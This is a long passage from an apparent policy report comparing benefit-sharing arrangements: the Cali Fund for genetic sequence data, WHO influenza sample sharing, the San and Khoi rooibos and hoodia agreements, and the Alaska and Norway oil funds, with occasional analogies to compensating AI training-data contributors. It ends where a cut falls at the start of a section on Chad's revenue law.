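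The third objection concerns how companies use the data. Guilherme Cintra of the IFPMA, the global trade group for drug makers, said that the scheme "relies on inaccurate assumptions about how data is used in the discovery of medicines". A company with $10 billion in revenue, 30% of it from products that draw on sequence data, would pay $10 million under the Cali terms, or $3 million if only those products counted. The second method seems fairer, but someone would have to trace sequences into products, which the flat levy is meant to avoid. Even the flat levy relies on companies to disclose that they use sequence data, because no authority checks.

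GSK suggested a subscription instead, with database access fees based on an organisation's size, which would spread the cost over more payers. Scholz and colleagues had warned that paywalls would end open access and make it harder to combine data from different databases. ICF compared a levy on profits, a flat fee and a subscription, and found that the levy would harm competition and innovation least.

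Governments could remove most of these objections by law. A statutory levy would deal with free-riding directly, since rivals in the same market would have to pay too. But Pakhi Das, an adviser at the campaign group Plant-for-the-Planet, told AFP that no country had or was discussing legislation to encourage contributions. In a March 2025 document, the ABPI, the British drug industry's trade association, urged Britain to discourage countries from putting the Cali agreement into national law, arguing that conflicting rules would weaken the "already weak" incentives to contribute. Conflicting rules are a real problem, but the industry is mainly defending the option not to pay, since it cites weak incentives while opposing the laws that would strengthen them.

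### Who would receive the money

Governments agreed in Cali that at least half of the fund should, where appropriate and subject to national law, support the needs that indigenous peoples and local communities identify for themselves. The money can go directly to communities through institutions they choose, or it can go through their governments. Paying through governments carries a risk of elite capture, though recipient countries must report what they did with the money.

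Negotiators listed three criteria for dividing the money among countries: the richness of a country's biodiversity, its needs, and the origin of the organisms behind the sequences. Paying by origin comes closest to rewarding suppliers for what they contributed, but when Makowska and Curran (2026) simulated different formulas, they found that giving priority to origin sends nearly half of the money to wealthy research economies and 6.4% to African countries. Presumably this is because rich countries have sequenced more of their own organisms and kept better records. Makowska and Curran also found that changing the formula's mathematical form and how it puts the criteria on a common scale could move up to 13 percentage points of the money away from Western countries, with no change to the stated weights.

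A training-data fund that paid by volume of text would have the same problem, since it would reward the places that already publish most. Scholz and colleagues avoided this for genetic sequences by limiting payments to low- and middle-income countries and, among those, paying more to the countries that contributed more data.

### What happened in Yerevan

Under the Cali decision, governments were supposed to set the thresholds and rates and adopt a formula for paying out the money at the next conference, held in Yerevan in October 2026. Three days before it closed, the conference's president was still asking ministers whether the fund should start operating at once or wait for better rules, according to the COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11*.

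Carbon Brief reports that countries signed off on all the major negotiating texts. The president's draft on the fund is the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, though the adopted wording may differ.

Governments would reaffirm the rates of 1% and 0.1%, still as indicative figures, and refer the study of thresholds and rates to a subsidiary body. A new working group would consider whether companies could pay on particular products. Governments would also gather views on the meaning of "direct and indirect use" of sequence data, a phrase they had used two years earlier to define who should pay.

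Certificates would be issued on a transitional basis. Only contributions that follow the agreed terms would earn one, so a large company could not get a certificate for a token gift. Their legal effect would remain unsettled, because countries were only to submit information on how they might recognise the certificates in national law. A company worried about paying twice would therefore not yet know what legal force its certificate had in countries such as Brazil or India.

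Early payouts would require the fund to reach $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had. Two or three companies of AstraZeneca's size, paying in full, could supply that in a year. The first $150 million would then split in half:

- $75 million for countries, with $15 million in equal shares, $7.5 million weighted towards lower incomes and $52.5 million according to an index of biodiversity.
- $75 million for indigenous peoples and local communities, with $67.5 million for those in developing countries and economies in transition, and $7.5 million for those in developed countries.

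This interim formula gives no weight to where the sequences came from. The money would go to places rich in wildlife, whether or not anyone had sequenced what lives there. This avoids the tilt towards rich countries that Makowska and Curran found, and it makes the fund a form of conservation aid, financed by companies and only loosely linked to what each country supplied.

The interim rules would lapse at the next conference, in Quito in 2028, when governments are due to review the whole scheme. Until then contributions remain voluntary, so the calculation for the company with $10 billion in revenue stays much the same. Landry cautions that it is too early to tell from the small sum collected so far whether the fund has failed, since governments may still create reasons to pay.

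### Influenza samples, which companies do pay for

Vaccine makers already pay for a different biological resource, samples of flu viruses. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus with the World Health Organization's laboratory network, objecting that companies used such samples to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. After years of negotiation, the WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011.

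Under the framework, makers of influenza vaccines, drugs and tests that use the network pay the WHO a combined $28 million a year, about half of what the network cost to run in 2010. Two years of contributions at that rate exceed all the money that countries have reported receiving under the Nagoya Protocol. Vaccine makers that want samples of viruses with pandemic potential also sign a contract that typically commits them to supply the WHO with a share of their vaccine in a pandemic, as a donation or at an affordable price.

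Like the Cali decision, the framework is not a treaty, so the lack of binding force cannot be the whole reason why the Cali Fund is empty. The influenza virus keeps changing, so manufacturers depend on the network's laboratories for new strains and the testing that goes with them, and the network controls access to both. In the earlier formula, this access gives each company a large $V$. There are also few enough companies for the WHO to know who they are and notice who has not paid. The payments are small relative to the industry's sales, which makes paying easier.

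This arrangement has the same weakness as the Nagoya Protocol, because its contracts cover physical samples but not published sequences. A laboratory can now build a virus's genes from a sequence, and some newer vaccines need only the genetic code. As these methods become routine, companies will have less reason to sign them.

Governments faced this problem again in the WHO's pandemic agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025. Manufacturers that join its system for sharing pathogens would give the WHO rapid access to 20% of their production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. The Assembly left the details of the system to an annex, which it had to adopt before countries could sign the agreement. The system is meant to cover genetic sequences as well as samples, so negotiators have to decide how open the sequence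 data should be. Requiring users to register and accept terms before downloading would restrict the open access that scientists rely on in an outbreak, but without that requirement a manufacturer could take the sequence and decline to join.

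## Payments to the San and Khoi for hoodia and rooibos

South Africa has tried two ways of paying communities for what they know about plants. In 2003 the San, the region's oldest inhabitants, won a share of the future income from a diet drug based on the hoodia plant, and received very little. In 2019 the San and the Khoi, who were traditionally herders, won a levy on the rooibos tea industry that brings in roughly R12 million (about $700,000) a year.

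### A share of a drug that never reached the market

San people used hoodia, a desert succulent, to suppress hunger and thirst. The Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), a state research body, identified the compounds responsible and applied for a patent in 1997. It licensed the patent to the British company Phytopharm, which brought in Pfizer and later Unilever. Nobody consulted the San, who numbered more than 100,000. Phytopharm's chief executive said he had not known that they still existed, according to Cultural Survival, an indigenous rights organisation.

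The San negotiated after the CSIR had patented and licensed the discovery. WIPO's *Leveraging Economic Growth through Benefit Sharing* records that the CSIR acknowledged their contribution in February 2002 and signed a contract in March 2003. The San would get 8% of the CSIR's milestone payments, due when a drug reached agreed stages of development, and 6% of its royalties once the drug was on sale. In return they agreed not to contest the patent or sign competing deals, and they had no right to claim co-ownership, according to a critique by Public Eye, a Swiss advocacy group.

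The San's 6% of the CSIR's royalties would be a much smaller share of sales. If the CSIR received 5% of sales, for example, the San would get 0.3%. Public Eye estimated their share at between 0.03% and 1.2% of net sales. If a drug sold $1 billion a year, as Pfizer hoped, the San would get between $300,000 and $12 million each year.

The San expected R8 million to R12 million in milestone payments over four years. SouthAfrica.info's *Indigenous plant benefits San* reports a first payment of R259,000, or about R2.60 for each San person. The CSIR would have needed R100 million from its licensees to pay the San even R8 million.

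The San's trust received some milestone payments, but Pfizer and then Unilever returned their licences and no product ever went on sale (Schroeder, Chennells and colleagues, *The Rooibos Benefit Sharing Agreement*, 2019). The money stopped without the CSIR breaking its promise, because milestone payments depended on further development and royalties depended on sales. Even if the San had negotiated 60% of the royalties instead of 6%, they would have received the same amount.

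A later San contract shows that a share of one product can bring in money if the product is sold. In 2008 the San Council made an agreement over a plant called sceletium. A South African company sells an extract of the plant as Zembrin, a remedy for anxiety and stress. The San's trust receives 5% of sales of the extract, plus 1% for the use of a San logo. The San share the proceeds equally with two communities in Namaqualand that had given the company an important lead.

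### How the rooibos levy came about

Rooibos is a shrub whose leaves make a caffeine-free tea. Companies had been selling it for about 150 years when the South African San Council wrote to the government in September 2010 to claim rights for the San as the primary holders of knowledge about the plant. Critics had just accused Nestlé of patenting uses of rooibos without the necessary agreements. Nestlé settled in 2014 by promising the San Council and the National Khoisan Council 3% of net sales of a new tea-vending product (Wynberg, 2020, *Rooibos*).

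The tea companies objected to paying because Khoi and San people had shared their knowledge with European settlers in the eighteenth century, long before any treaty on the subject. The companies also said they were trading a plant, not researching it. This second objection would probably have succeeded under the Nagoya Protocol alone, which does not cover ordinary trade. But South Africa's Biodiversity Act of 2004 also covers the sale of an unchanged native plant if its commercial use draws on traditional knowledge.

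A government-commissioned study then found no evidence to dispute the San and Khoi claim, and officials urged anyone trading in rooibos to negotiate. The companies feared they would not get a licence to operate without an agreement, according to the University of Cape Town's *San and Khoi claim benefits from rooibos*. The San and Khoi had little money. The San's lawyer worked mostly unpaid, and the Khoi relied on Natural Justice, a non-profit legal organisation that raised its own funds.

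Rooibos processors, the companies that clean, dry and pasteurise the leaves, pay the San and Khoi 1.5% of the farm-gate price, which is the price processors pay growers for unprocessed rooibos. No one calculated what the San and Khoi's knowledge was worth. The parties argued over what the industry could afford and what would be fair restitution, exchanged several financial models, and needed a mediator to settle on the rate.

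The rooibos levy is 1.5% of the price growers receive, whereas the rates of 1% to 3% that *Friends with benefits*, a 2026 review of plant agreements, found in four other contracts apply to sales of the finished product. If a grower receives R10 for leaves that a shop sells as tea for R50, the levy is 15 cents, or 0.3% of the shop price. Chantal Revell, a trustee on the Khoi side, told the magazine Geographical that people generally felt 1.5% was too low. The industry obtained a clause requiring any review of the rate to consider the processors' economic viability.

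### Three payments, and money left in the bank

The parties signed in March 2019, and the levy applied from 1 January of that year. *Khoi and San communities to reap benefits from rooibos plant* (HeraldLIVE, 2019) forecast that it would raise about R9 million a year. Ten processors paid just over R12.2 million for the first year, which implies they had bought about R813 million of rooibos.

The processors paid this money into a state bioprospecting fund. Cotterill (2021) reported in *South Africa's indigenous rooibos tea farmers seek a fairer deal* that the communities had received nothing two years after the signing. The San and Khoi trusts received the first payout in July 2022. Two payments of similar size followed, but *Geographical* found that the money was still in the trusts' bank accounts five years after the signing.

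Even so, the San's half of the first payment was about 24 times their first hoodia payment, before allowing for inflation.

Trapido wrote in *Identity, equity, clarity — and a cup of tea* (October 2026) that South Africa's agreements on rooibos and two other plants recognise traditional knowledge but need greater transparency.

### Who counts as a community

The San Council began the claim alone, but its leaders accepted that the Khoi had a similar claim. They also knew of a benefit-sharing project with Maya communities in Chiapas, Mexico, that had collapsed over who could speak for them. The San and Khoi councils therefore agreed early on to negotiate together and divide everything equally. The equal split prevented a dispute that could have ended the talks, but it was not based on how much each people had contributed or how many members each had. The councils' roles still overlap, since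 the National Khoisan Council also lists the San among the groups it represents.

Deciding who was Khoi was harder. Apartheid officials had classified Khoi people as "Coloured", together with millions of others, and many descendants do not know their origins. Under the rules in Natural Justice's *The Khoikhoi Peoples' Rooibos Biocultural Community Protocol* (2020), which the Khoi side adopted, a person qualifies by identifying as Khoikhoi and being accepted by a Khoikhoi community. The recognised communities are those that the National Khoisan Council represents and the rooibos farming communities of the Cederberg, the mountains where the plant grows. A person makes a claim by approaching a community leader.

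These rules give the council considerable power over who is eligible, although Nelson Mandela's government set it up in 1999 to negotiate constitutional recognition. Natural Justice, which represented the council, says that the council spoke for some thirty communities in the rooibos talks and that the government accepts it as legitimate. Wynberg, Bam Hutchison and Ives (2025), in *Indigenous farmers see little gain from rooibos agreement*, reply that the two councils do not represent all Khoi-San groups. Any scheme that pays a community for something its members hold in common, such as a language, will also face the question of who represents them.

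The protocol also sets out how to divide the Khoi half. It reserves 65% for six groupings in equal shares and 35% for running the trust and funding the council. Applied to the first payment, the rules give these amounts:

| Recipient | Share of the whole levy | Amount from R12.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| San trust | 50% | R6.1 million |
| Khoi trust's administration and the National Khoisan Council | 17.5% | R2.1 million |
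| Griqua, Nama, Koranna and Cape Khoi communities | 5.4% each | R660,000 each |
| Cederberg farming communities | 5.4% | R660,000 |
| An additional community grouping | 5.4% | R660,000 |

These are planned shares, not audited spending. Administration and the council would together receive more than three times as much as any one grouping. There is a case for this. The council had never had a government budget, and a trust that serves scattered communities has to pay for meetings and audits whether it handles R6 million or R60 million. But the council also supplies five of the trustees, including the chair, so it helps govern the trust that funds it. The two main Cederberg farming areas have one trustee each.

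The trust has safeguards against elite capture. Three government departments have seats on its board, an auditor reports each year, and a community must submit a budget and a plan before it receives anything. The San's trustees are unpaid. These checks make theft harder, but they also slow payment, particularly to poor communities that have nobody to write the application. Wynberg and colleagues warn that agreements of this kind may benefit only the few who are politically connected and organised, though they do not accuse anyone of taking money.

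### The farmers who grow rooibos

The sharpest dispute concerns the Cederberg's small-scale farmers, many of them descended from the Khoi, the San, slaves and European settlers. Wynberg and colleagues say that many of these farmers took no part in the negotiations and entered the agreement only through the National Khoisan Council. Schroeder and colleagues say that the farming communities had elected representatives in the Khoi delegation by 2013. Both accounts can be true, because the farmers' delegates sat with the Khoi and had no separate standing. Both teams have ties to the people they defend. Schroeder's co-authors include the San's lawyer, and Wynberg's team has worked with small farmers for decades.

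The farmers' share supports Wynberg's side. Wynberg and colleagues put it at 5% of the benefits, close to the 5.4% in the table. The government hoped the deal would help about 160 small farmers in two cooperatives. If these farmers split the Cederberg money equally, each would get about R4,100 ($240) a year.

Wynberg and colleagues also object that small farmers help to pay the levy, because the processors who hand it over can recover some of it by paying growers less. Indigenous farmers grow about 2% of the crop, so if processors passed the whole cost back to growers, these farmers would lose about R240,000 a year. This is less than their R660,000 share, so they would gain overall once the trust paid them. Until then, they could lose a little at every harvest while their share stayed in the bank.

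Some farmers identify as Khoi-San but do not accept the councils' authority, and others consider themselves Coloured and feel no connection to a Khoi-San identity. Under the protocol, a Griqua person who has never seen the plant growing can qualify, while a Cederberg farmer who calls himself Coloured does not, even if his family has gathered rooibos for generations. The councils can fairly answer that the levy pays for knowledge that ancestors handed down, not for farming. But later growers and researchers also added knowledge. In the 1920s a local woman, Tryntjie Swarts, found out where to collect rooibos seed, which allowed the industry to expand.

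The levy also leaves ownership of the industry unchanged. White farmers cultivate about 93% of the planted area. In the village of Wupperthal, the 77 members of one cooperative rent their plots from the Moravian Church and hesitate to invest in land they might lose. Revell says some of the trust's money will help farmers secure land, though she expects it to take years to lift even one community out of poverty. She also called the recognition a proud moment, and that benefit did not have to wait for the trusts to pay out.

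### One region and ten buyers

The levy on rooibos is unusually easy to collect. Rooibos grows commercially in only one part of South Africa, and since 2021 EU rules have reserved the name for tea from that area. Processors therefore cannot avoid the levy by buying from another country, as they might with a plant that grows on both sides of a border. All the leaves pass through processors before export, so the state can collect from ten companies instead of tracing sales abroad. Because every processor has to pay, the levy also avoids the free-riding that has kept the Cali Fund nearly empty.

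Rooibos grew in only one region long before 2019, yet the industry paid no levy then. It began paying because the law covered ordinary trade and the government could withhold permits. A processor that buys R100 million of leaves owes a levy of R1.5 million and could lose its whole business if it refuses. A windfall does not make refusal more attractive, because a larger company has more to lose. The arrangement has not yet faced a serious downturn, when processors might invoke the clause on viability.

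Hoodia was also easy to monitor, because one state body held the patent and knew who its licensees were. But a levy on hoodia sales would have raised nothing, since there were no sales. By the time the San and Khoi could charge for rooibos, other people had spent a century finding out that it would sell. An existing market therefore mattered more than the choice between a levy and a contract, as the sceletium agreement also suggests.

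The levy is collected so early in the supply chain that it doesn't reflect the value of the final product. A company that buys R1 million of leaves adds R15,000 to the levy whether it makes cheap teabags or expensive skin cream. Schroeder and colleagues argue that the levy covers cosmetics and extracts as well as tea, but it is charged only on the leaves used to make them. Wynberg counted 141 patent entries for rooibos by 2018, up from 95 in 2009, 67 of which Japanese companies had filed. The levy gives the San and Khoi no share of what those patents earn.

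The buchu and honeybush industries have begun to adopt the rooibos model. Honeybush is a tea like rooibos, but buchu is also used in flavourings and fragrances, so regular payments from buchu would be better evidence that the model can work for plants with more varied uses.

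## The oil funds of Alaska and Norway

Alaska and Norway both put oil money into public investment funds. Alaska's fund helps pay for state government and sends an equal cash dividend to nearly every resident each autumn. Norway's fund, the largest of its kind in the world, pays no dividends and covers about a quarter of the national budget. Both governments owned their main oil fields, so companies had to pay them before pumping anything. It has been harder to stop later politicians from spending the savings or changing who benefits.

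### Where Alaska's money comes from

In the late 1960s oil companies found a huge field on state-owned land at Prudhoe Bay, Alaska. The state's entire budget in 1969 was $124 million. By fiscal 1981 its petroleum revenue was $3.7 billion, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zobel v. Williams* (1982). *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) recounts that legislators quickly spent an early windfall of nearly $900 million, and residents worried that the rest of the oil money would be spent the same way.

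In 1976 Alaskan voters amended the state constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state must deposit at least 25% of its mineral royalties, lease payments and similar income, and the fund's managers may invest this principal only in ways that earn income. Governor Jay Hammond proposed the fund to save part of a non-renewable resource for later generations and to limit wasteful spending. His version also covered taxes on oil production, but the final text left them out.

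The state cannot spend the fund's principal unless Alaskans amend the constitution again. The investment income goes into a separate account called the earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend through the annual budget. A 2018 law limits the yearly withdrawal to 5% of the fund's average value over five recent years. Alaska News' *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year* (2026) reports that the state withdrew $4.0 billion for the fiscal 2027 budget and dividend, which implies an average value of about $80 billion.

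Alaska's Permanent Fund started with a deposit of $734,000 and was worth $91.9 billion at the end of fiscal 2026. That year it supplied the state with $3.8 billion, about two-thirds of the revenue that lawmakers can spend on any purpose, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026).

### The dividend that rewarded long residence

The legislature's first dividend law, passed in 1980, would have given each adult $50 for every year of residence since 1959, the year of statehood. A newcomer would have received $50 and a resident since statehood $1,050. A couple who had moved to Alaska in 1978 sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law 8–1 before the state had paid anyone.

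Alaska argued that the larger payments rewarded longer-term residents for what they had contributed to the state. The majority replied that rewarding citizens for past contributions "is not a legitimate state purpose". Chief Justice Burger reasoned that if Alaska could scale dividends by length of residence, other states could do the same with university tuition or taxes. He also quoted an Alaskan legislator who pointed out that newcomers brought the skills and money that built the oil pipeline.

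The state also argued that equal shares would encourage recklessness, because residents who expected to split the income with a much larger population in twenty years would want risky investments and rapid drilling now. The Court answered that, even if this were true, it could not justify paying people more for years they had lived in Alaska before the law existed.

Justice Brennan added that length of residence has "only the most tenuous relation" to what a person has done for the state. Justice O'Connor agreed that the law was invalid, but because it disadvantaged people who moved from other states. She thought a state could reasonably reward contributions in some cases, for example by paying people according to their years of volunteer work.

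The ruling doesn't prevent a company from paying authors or data workers for what they supply, because the constitutional guarantee of equal protection binds governments. It is an obstacle to an American state that wants to pay some residents a larger dividend as thanks for past contributions. Years spent online would measure a person's contribution to AI as poorly as years in Alaska measured service to the state. A state that measured contributions accurately would be closer to O'Connor's example of paying volunteers, but she warned that the majority's reasoning would rule out those payments too. Alaska avoided the problem by paying everyone the same amount.

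### The formula and the governor's veto

The first equal dividends, of $1,000 each, went out in 1982. The formula that the legislature wrote into law takes 21% of the fund's net income over the last five years, sets aside half of that for dividends and divides it by the number of eligible residents:

$$D = \frac{0.5 \times 0.21 \times (Y_1 + Y_2 + Y_3 + Y_4 + Y_5)}{N}.$$

Here $D$ is the dividend, the $Y$s are the fund's yearly incomes and $N$ is the number of recipients. Using five years of income softens a bad year in the markets. If the fund's income averaged $5 billion a year and 600,000 people qualified, each would receive $4,375. Children receive the same amount as adults. Most people qualify after a full year in the state, though a felony conviction can disqualify them. Between 1982 and 2015 the yearly dividend ranged from $331 to $2,072.

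In 2016, after a collapse in oil prices had left the state with a large deficit, the legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required. Governor Bill Walker used his line-item veto to cut the sum to $695.65 million. Each resident received $1,022, about half of what they had expected. Legislators could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters majority, but they did not hold a vote.

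State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. Alaska's constitution forbids the state to earmark revenue, but the 1976 amendment made an exception for the Permanent Fund. The amendment also sends the fund's income to the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". Wielechowski argued that the dividend formula was such a law, so the state had to pay dividends automatically. A 1980 opinion by the state's attorney general that automatic dividends were probably lawful gave his argument some support.

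The Alaska Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). It held that the exception covers money going into the fund, not the income coming out. The judges found almost no discussion in 1976 of earmarking the income, and expected that voters would have debated so large a change. Dividends therefore need an annual appropriation, which the governor can veto. The dividend had always been less secure than it looked, because the legislature had appropriated the money every year since 1982, apparently to avoid this legal question.

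Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* reports the plaintiffs' complaint that "the governor can ignore mandatory, statutory language that requires dividend payments", and that the legislature could do the same. Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024) explains that the legislature has set the amount in budget negotiations since 2017. Payments have stayed below what the statutory formula would give.

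The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the smallest ever after inflation. Governor Mike Dunleavy had proposed about $3,900, roughly the amount due under the formula, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The 2026 payment was $1,200, including $200 for energy costs, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). The dividend itself stayed at $1,000 while the fund had one of its best years.

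### Why the principal survived and the dividend shrank

Spending the principal would require a constitutional amendment approved by two-thirds of each house of the legislature and a majority of voters. Walker could halve the dividend by vetoing the money, as long as just over a quarter of legislators were unwilling to override him. During the same budget crisis, the state kept its promise about the principal but broke its promise about the dividend.

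Politicians who cut the dividend also risk losing votes. The Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) notes that since 2020 lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years. Residents received $1,702 in 2024, $1,000 in 2025 and $1,200 in 2026, counting energy payments. This suggests that fear of voters protects part of the dividend in election years.

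The dividend also competes with public services. The 2025 payment cost about $685 million, more than any state department except education and health. Alaska has had no personal income tax since 1980, so a lawmaker who wants to restore the full dividend must usually cut services, introduce a new tax or take more than 5% from the fund. Protecting an asset therefore does not guarantee any person a share of its income. Alaskans could add the dividend to the constitution, but that would weaken yearly control over spending. The constitution's framers wanted to preserve that control and called earmarking "a fiscal evil".

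Even the principal's protection covers only its dollar amount, not its buying power. Lawmakers can offset inflation by moving some of the earnings into the principal, but in fiscal 2026 they did not do so for the second year in a row, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026). Without such transfers, 3% inflation would reduce the principal's buying power by about a quarter in ten years.

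### What the dividend did for work and poverty

Jones and Marinescu asked whether paying everyone every year makes people work less. Nearly all Alaskans receive the dividend, so the two economists had no comparison group within the state. They built a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. They chose the weights to match Alaska's employment, industries, ages and education between 1977 and 1981, and then compared the real and synthetic states from 1982 to 2014. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, they ran 1,836 placebo comparisons in which they pretended that a dividend had begun in other states or years.

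Alaska's employment rate was 0.1 percentage points higher than synthetic Alaska's, and 94% of the placebos produced a larger gap. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 3.3. It includes the 1.7-point fall that research on Swedish lottery winners implies for payments of this size. A very large fall in employment is therefore unlikely, but a modest one remains possible.

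Part-time work did increase, by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Most of the rise seems to have come from married women, whose part-time rate rose by 3.5 points. Some people may have cut their hours, but others may have entered the workforce by starting part-time jobs. The increase is less secure than it first appears, because when Jones and Marinescu used the same comparison states for employment and part-time work, employment rose by 3.2 points and the change in part-time work was no longer statistically significant.

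Their preferred explanation for the steady employment rate is that people spend their dividends locally and businesses hire more staff. They calculate that this spending would add about 1.0 point to employment, offsetting much of the 1.7-point loss. As this explanation predicts, employment fell in industries that sell mainly outside the state and held steady in local services, but synthetic Alaska was a poor match for the real one in these comparisons.

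The dividend, about $3,900 a year for the average household, may also have been too small to affect many decisions about work. Because the money came from oil, the study cannot show how workers would respond if the government raised taxes to pay for a dividend.

In 2025 the federal poverty guideline for a family of four in Alaska was about $40,000. If the family had $30,000 of other income, four dividends of $1,000 would raise its total to $34,000, still below the guideline. Dividends of $3,900 each would raise it to $45,600. Fortune (2025) described a mother with two sons whose dividends would cover a $2,600 bill. In a 2017 survey that Jones and Marinescu cite, 40% of Alaskans said dividends had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference in their lives over five years, and 20% said they had made no difference.

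A dividend would reduce poverty less if the state cut other help for poor people to pay for it. Jones and Marinescu found no significant change in Alaska's spending on welfare and transfers, though the comparison states were again a poor match for Alaska.

Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, argues that cutting the dividend falls hardest on middle- and lower-income families. Keithley campaigns for larger dividends, but the arithmetic supports him. Losing $2,900 a person costs a family of four $11,600, which is 23% of a $50,000 income and 2.3% of a $500,000 income. But this comparison leaves out the schools and health programmes that compete with the dividend for state money. Poorer families use these too, so the net effect depends on what the state would otherwise have cut.

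### Norway's limit on withdrawals

Norway puts all its net petroleum income into the Government Pension Fund Global. The income comes from taxes on oil companies, the state's stakes in oil and gas fields, and dividends from Equinor, the majority state-owned energy company. The finance ministry is responsible for the fund, and the central bank, Norges Bank, invests it abroad. Only Parliament can move money from the fund into the budget, as the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework* explains.

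Since 2001 Norwegian governments have followed a guideline that withdrawals should, over time, match the fund's expected real return, which is its return after inflation. If the estimate is right, Norway spends the earnings and keeps the fund's buying power for later generations. The government first put the expected return at 4% and lowered it to 3% in 2017. Because the guideline is an average to aim for rather than a strict yearly ceiling, the government can spend more in a recession and less in a boom, and it spreads its response to large market swings over several years.

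Norway's government proposed spending NOK 608.4 billion of oil money in 2027, or 2.7% of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). These figures imply a fund of about NOK 22.5 trillion, or roughly $2.2 trillion at ten kroner to the dollar. Spending 3% of the fund would allow about NOK 676 billion. In November a budget deal added NOK 7.4 billion, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026), using about a ninth of the remaining room.

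Norwegians receive this money as public services. The proposal came to nearly NOK 109,000 (about $11,000) a person, whereas Alaska withdraws about $5,000 a person, including the dividend. A Norwegian who doesn't use a particular service gets nothing from that part of the spending, but the government doesn't have to divide the money between cheques and services such as schools and hospitals.

### Why Norway's rule has held

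| Promise | Legal form | What it takes to break it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska keeps the principal invested | Constitution | An amendment that voters approve | Kept |
| Alaska withdraws no more than 5% a year | Ordinary law | A budget vote | Recent withdrawals fit the limit |
| Alaska pays dividends by the formula | Ordinary law | A budget vote or the governor's veto | Broken since 2016 |
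| Norway spends only the expected real return | Guideline | A budget vote | Kept over time |

Legal strength explains why Alaska's principal is safe, but not the rest of the table. Norway's guideline has less legal force than the law that set Alaska's dividend, yet it has lasted longer than that law did once money became scarce.

Norway already had a professional civil service, working courts and an effective tax system before it found oil. Taxes and other non-oil income still pay for about three-quarters of the budget. Norway can therefore raise more money without drawing more from its fund, whereas Alaska relies on its fund for most of its flexible revenue.

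Parties on both sides have also accepted the guideline. A Labour government introduced it in 2001. The Progress Party, which had wanted to spend more oil money, later joined a coalition, and its finance minister, Siv Jensen, lowered the expected return to 3%. This was a limited test of commitment because withdrawals were already below 3%, as NewsInEnglish.no reported. The change took no money away from the budget, but it removed the option of spending up to the old limit.

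Norwegian governments publish the withdrawal as a percentage of the fund every year, and journalists report it the same day, so voters and opposition parties can see whether a budget exceeds 3%. According to NewsInEnglish.no, governments have also held back because they feared that too much oil spending would overheat the economy. Higher prices and interest rates could reach voters before the next election, so a government that overspends may lose support quickly. Alaska's budget is public too, so transparency alone would not have been enough to restrain spending.

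Norway has also been lucky, because its fund has grown so much that politicians could follow the guideline and still spend more almost every year. In 2025 the IMF, the international lender that reviews its members' economies, credited the guideline with helping to protect later generations. But it also warned that spending was rising in good times, when the economy did not need it. If the fund lost value, Norway might have to cut its budget suddenly or draw too heavily on its savings.

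At the spending proposed for 2027, a fall of just over 10% in the value of Norway's fund would push the withdrawal above the 3% guideline, and a fall of 30% would push it to almost 3.9%. The guideline lets governments adjust over several years, so exceeding 3% for a while would not break it. A long slump would be a harder test, because every party would have to defend cuts to services that voters had come to expect.

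### Whether weaker states could copy them

Critics of using the two funds as models argue that the funds worked because their governments were already accountable. A ruler who controls the courts, the auditors and the central bank can ignore a withdrawal rule, and governments in Chad and Papua New Guinea broke written agreements about resource money. On this view, the funds get credit for restraint that the institutions of rich democracies would have imposed anyway.

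The objection is strong against copying Norway's guideline, which has no outside enforcer, but weaker against protecting the principal as Alaska did, because a budget majority cannot by itself remove the requirement for a public vote. That requirement still depends on honest elections and on a government that obeys judges.

Equal cash payments might help in a country with weaker institutions by giving people a reason to defend the fund, since officials find it harder to divert money that every resident knows they should receive. Alaskans noticed immediately when Governor Walker halved their dividend. But Alaska had free elections and independent courts, and the cut still happened, so popularity alone cannot protect a dividend. A poorer country would also need a reliable list of residents and a way to pay people without bank accounts.

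Alaska's example is even harder to apply to AI, because Alaska started with land it already owned. Campaigners who want the public to own shares in AI companies often cite the Permanent Fund, but a government would first have to get those shares through purchase, taxation or negotiation. A country with no large AI company would have little to bargain with.

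## Broken revenue agreements in Chad and Papua New Guinea

Alaska and Norway wrote their own rules for oil money, but foreign institutions helped write the rules for resource revenue in Chad and Papua New Guinea. The World Bank supported a pipeline for Chad's oil on condition that Chad pass a law on how to spend the revenue. Chad's parliament rewrote the law two years after the first oil exports. In Papua New Guinea, the mining company BHP handed its majority stake in a copper mine to a new company in Singapore, which had to spend the income on development. Papua New Guinea's parliament cancelled the Singapore company's shares in the mine in 2013, but the money the company had already saved abroad is still there.

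### Chad's revenue law

Chad has no coast, so exporting oil from its southern fields required a pipeline of about 1,070 kilometres through Cameroon. According to *Petroleum blues* (Gould and Winters, 2012), Exxon, which led the oil companies, said it would not proceed without the World Bank. *Project Financing and Political Risk Mitigation* explains the reasoning: a government will hesitate to break its word if it might lose future loans from a lender like the Bank.

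Critics warned that President Idriss Déby, who had taken power by force in 1990, would spend the money on weapons and allies. The Bank therefore insisted on a revenue law, which Chad adopted in January 1999. Once Chad had made its debt payments, the law divided each $100 of oil royalties as follows:

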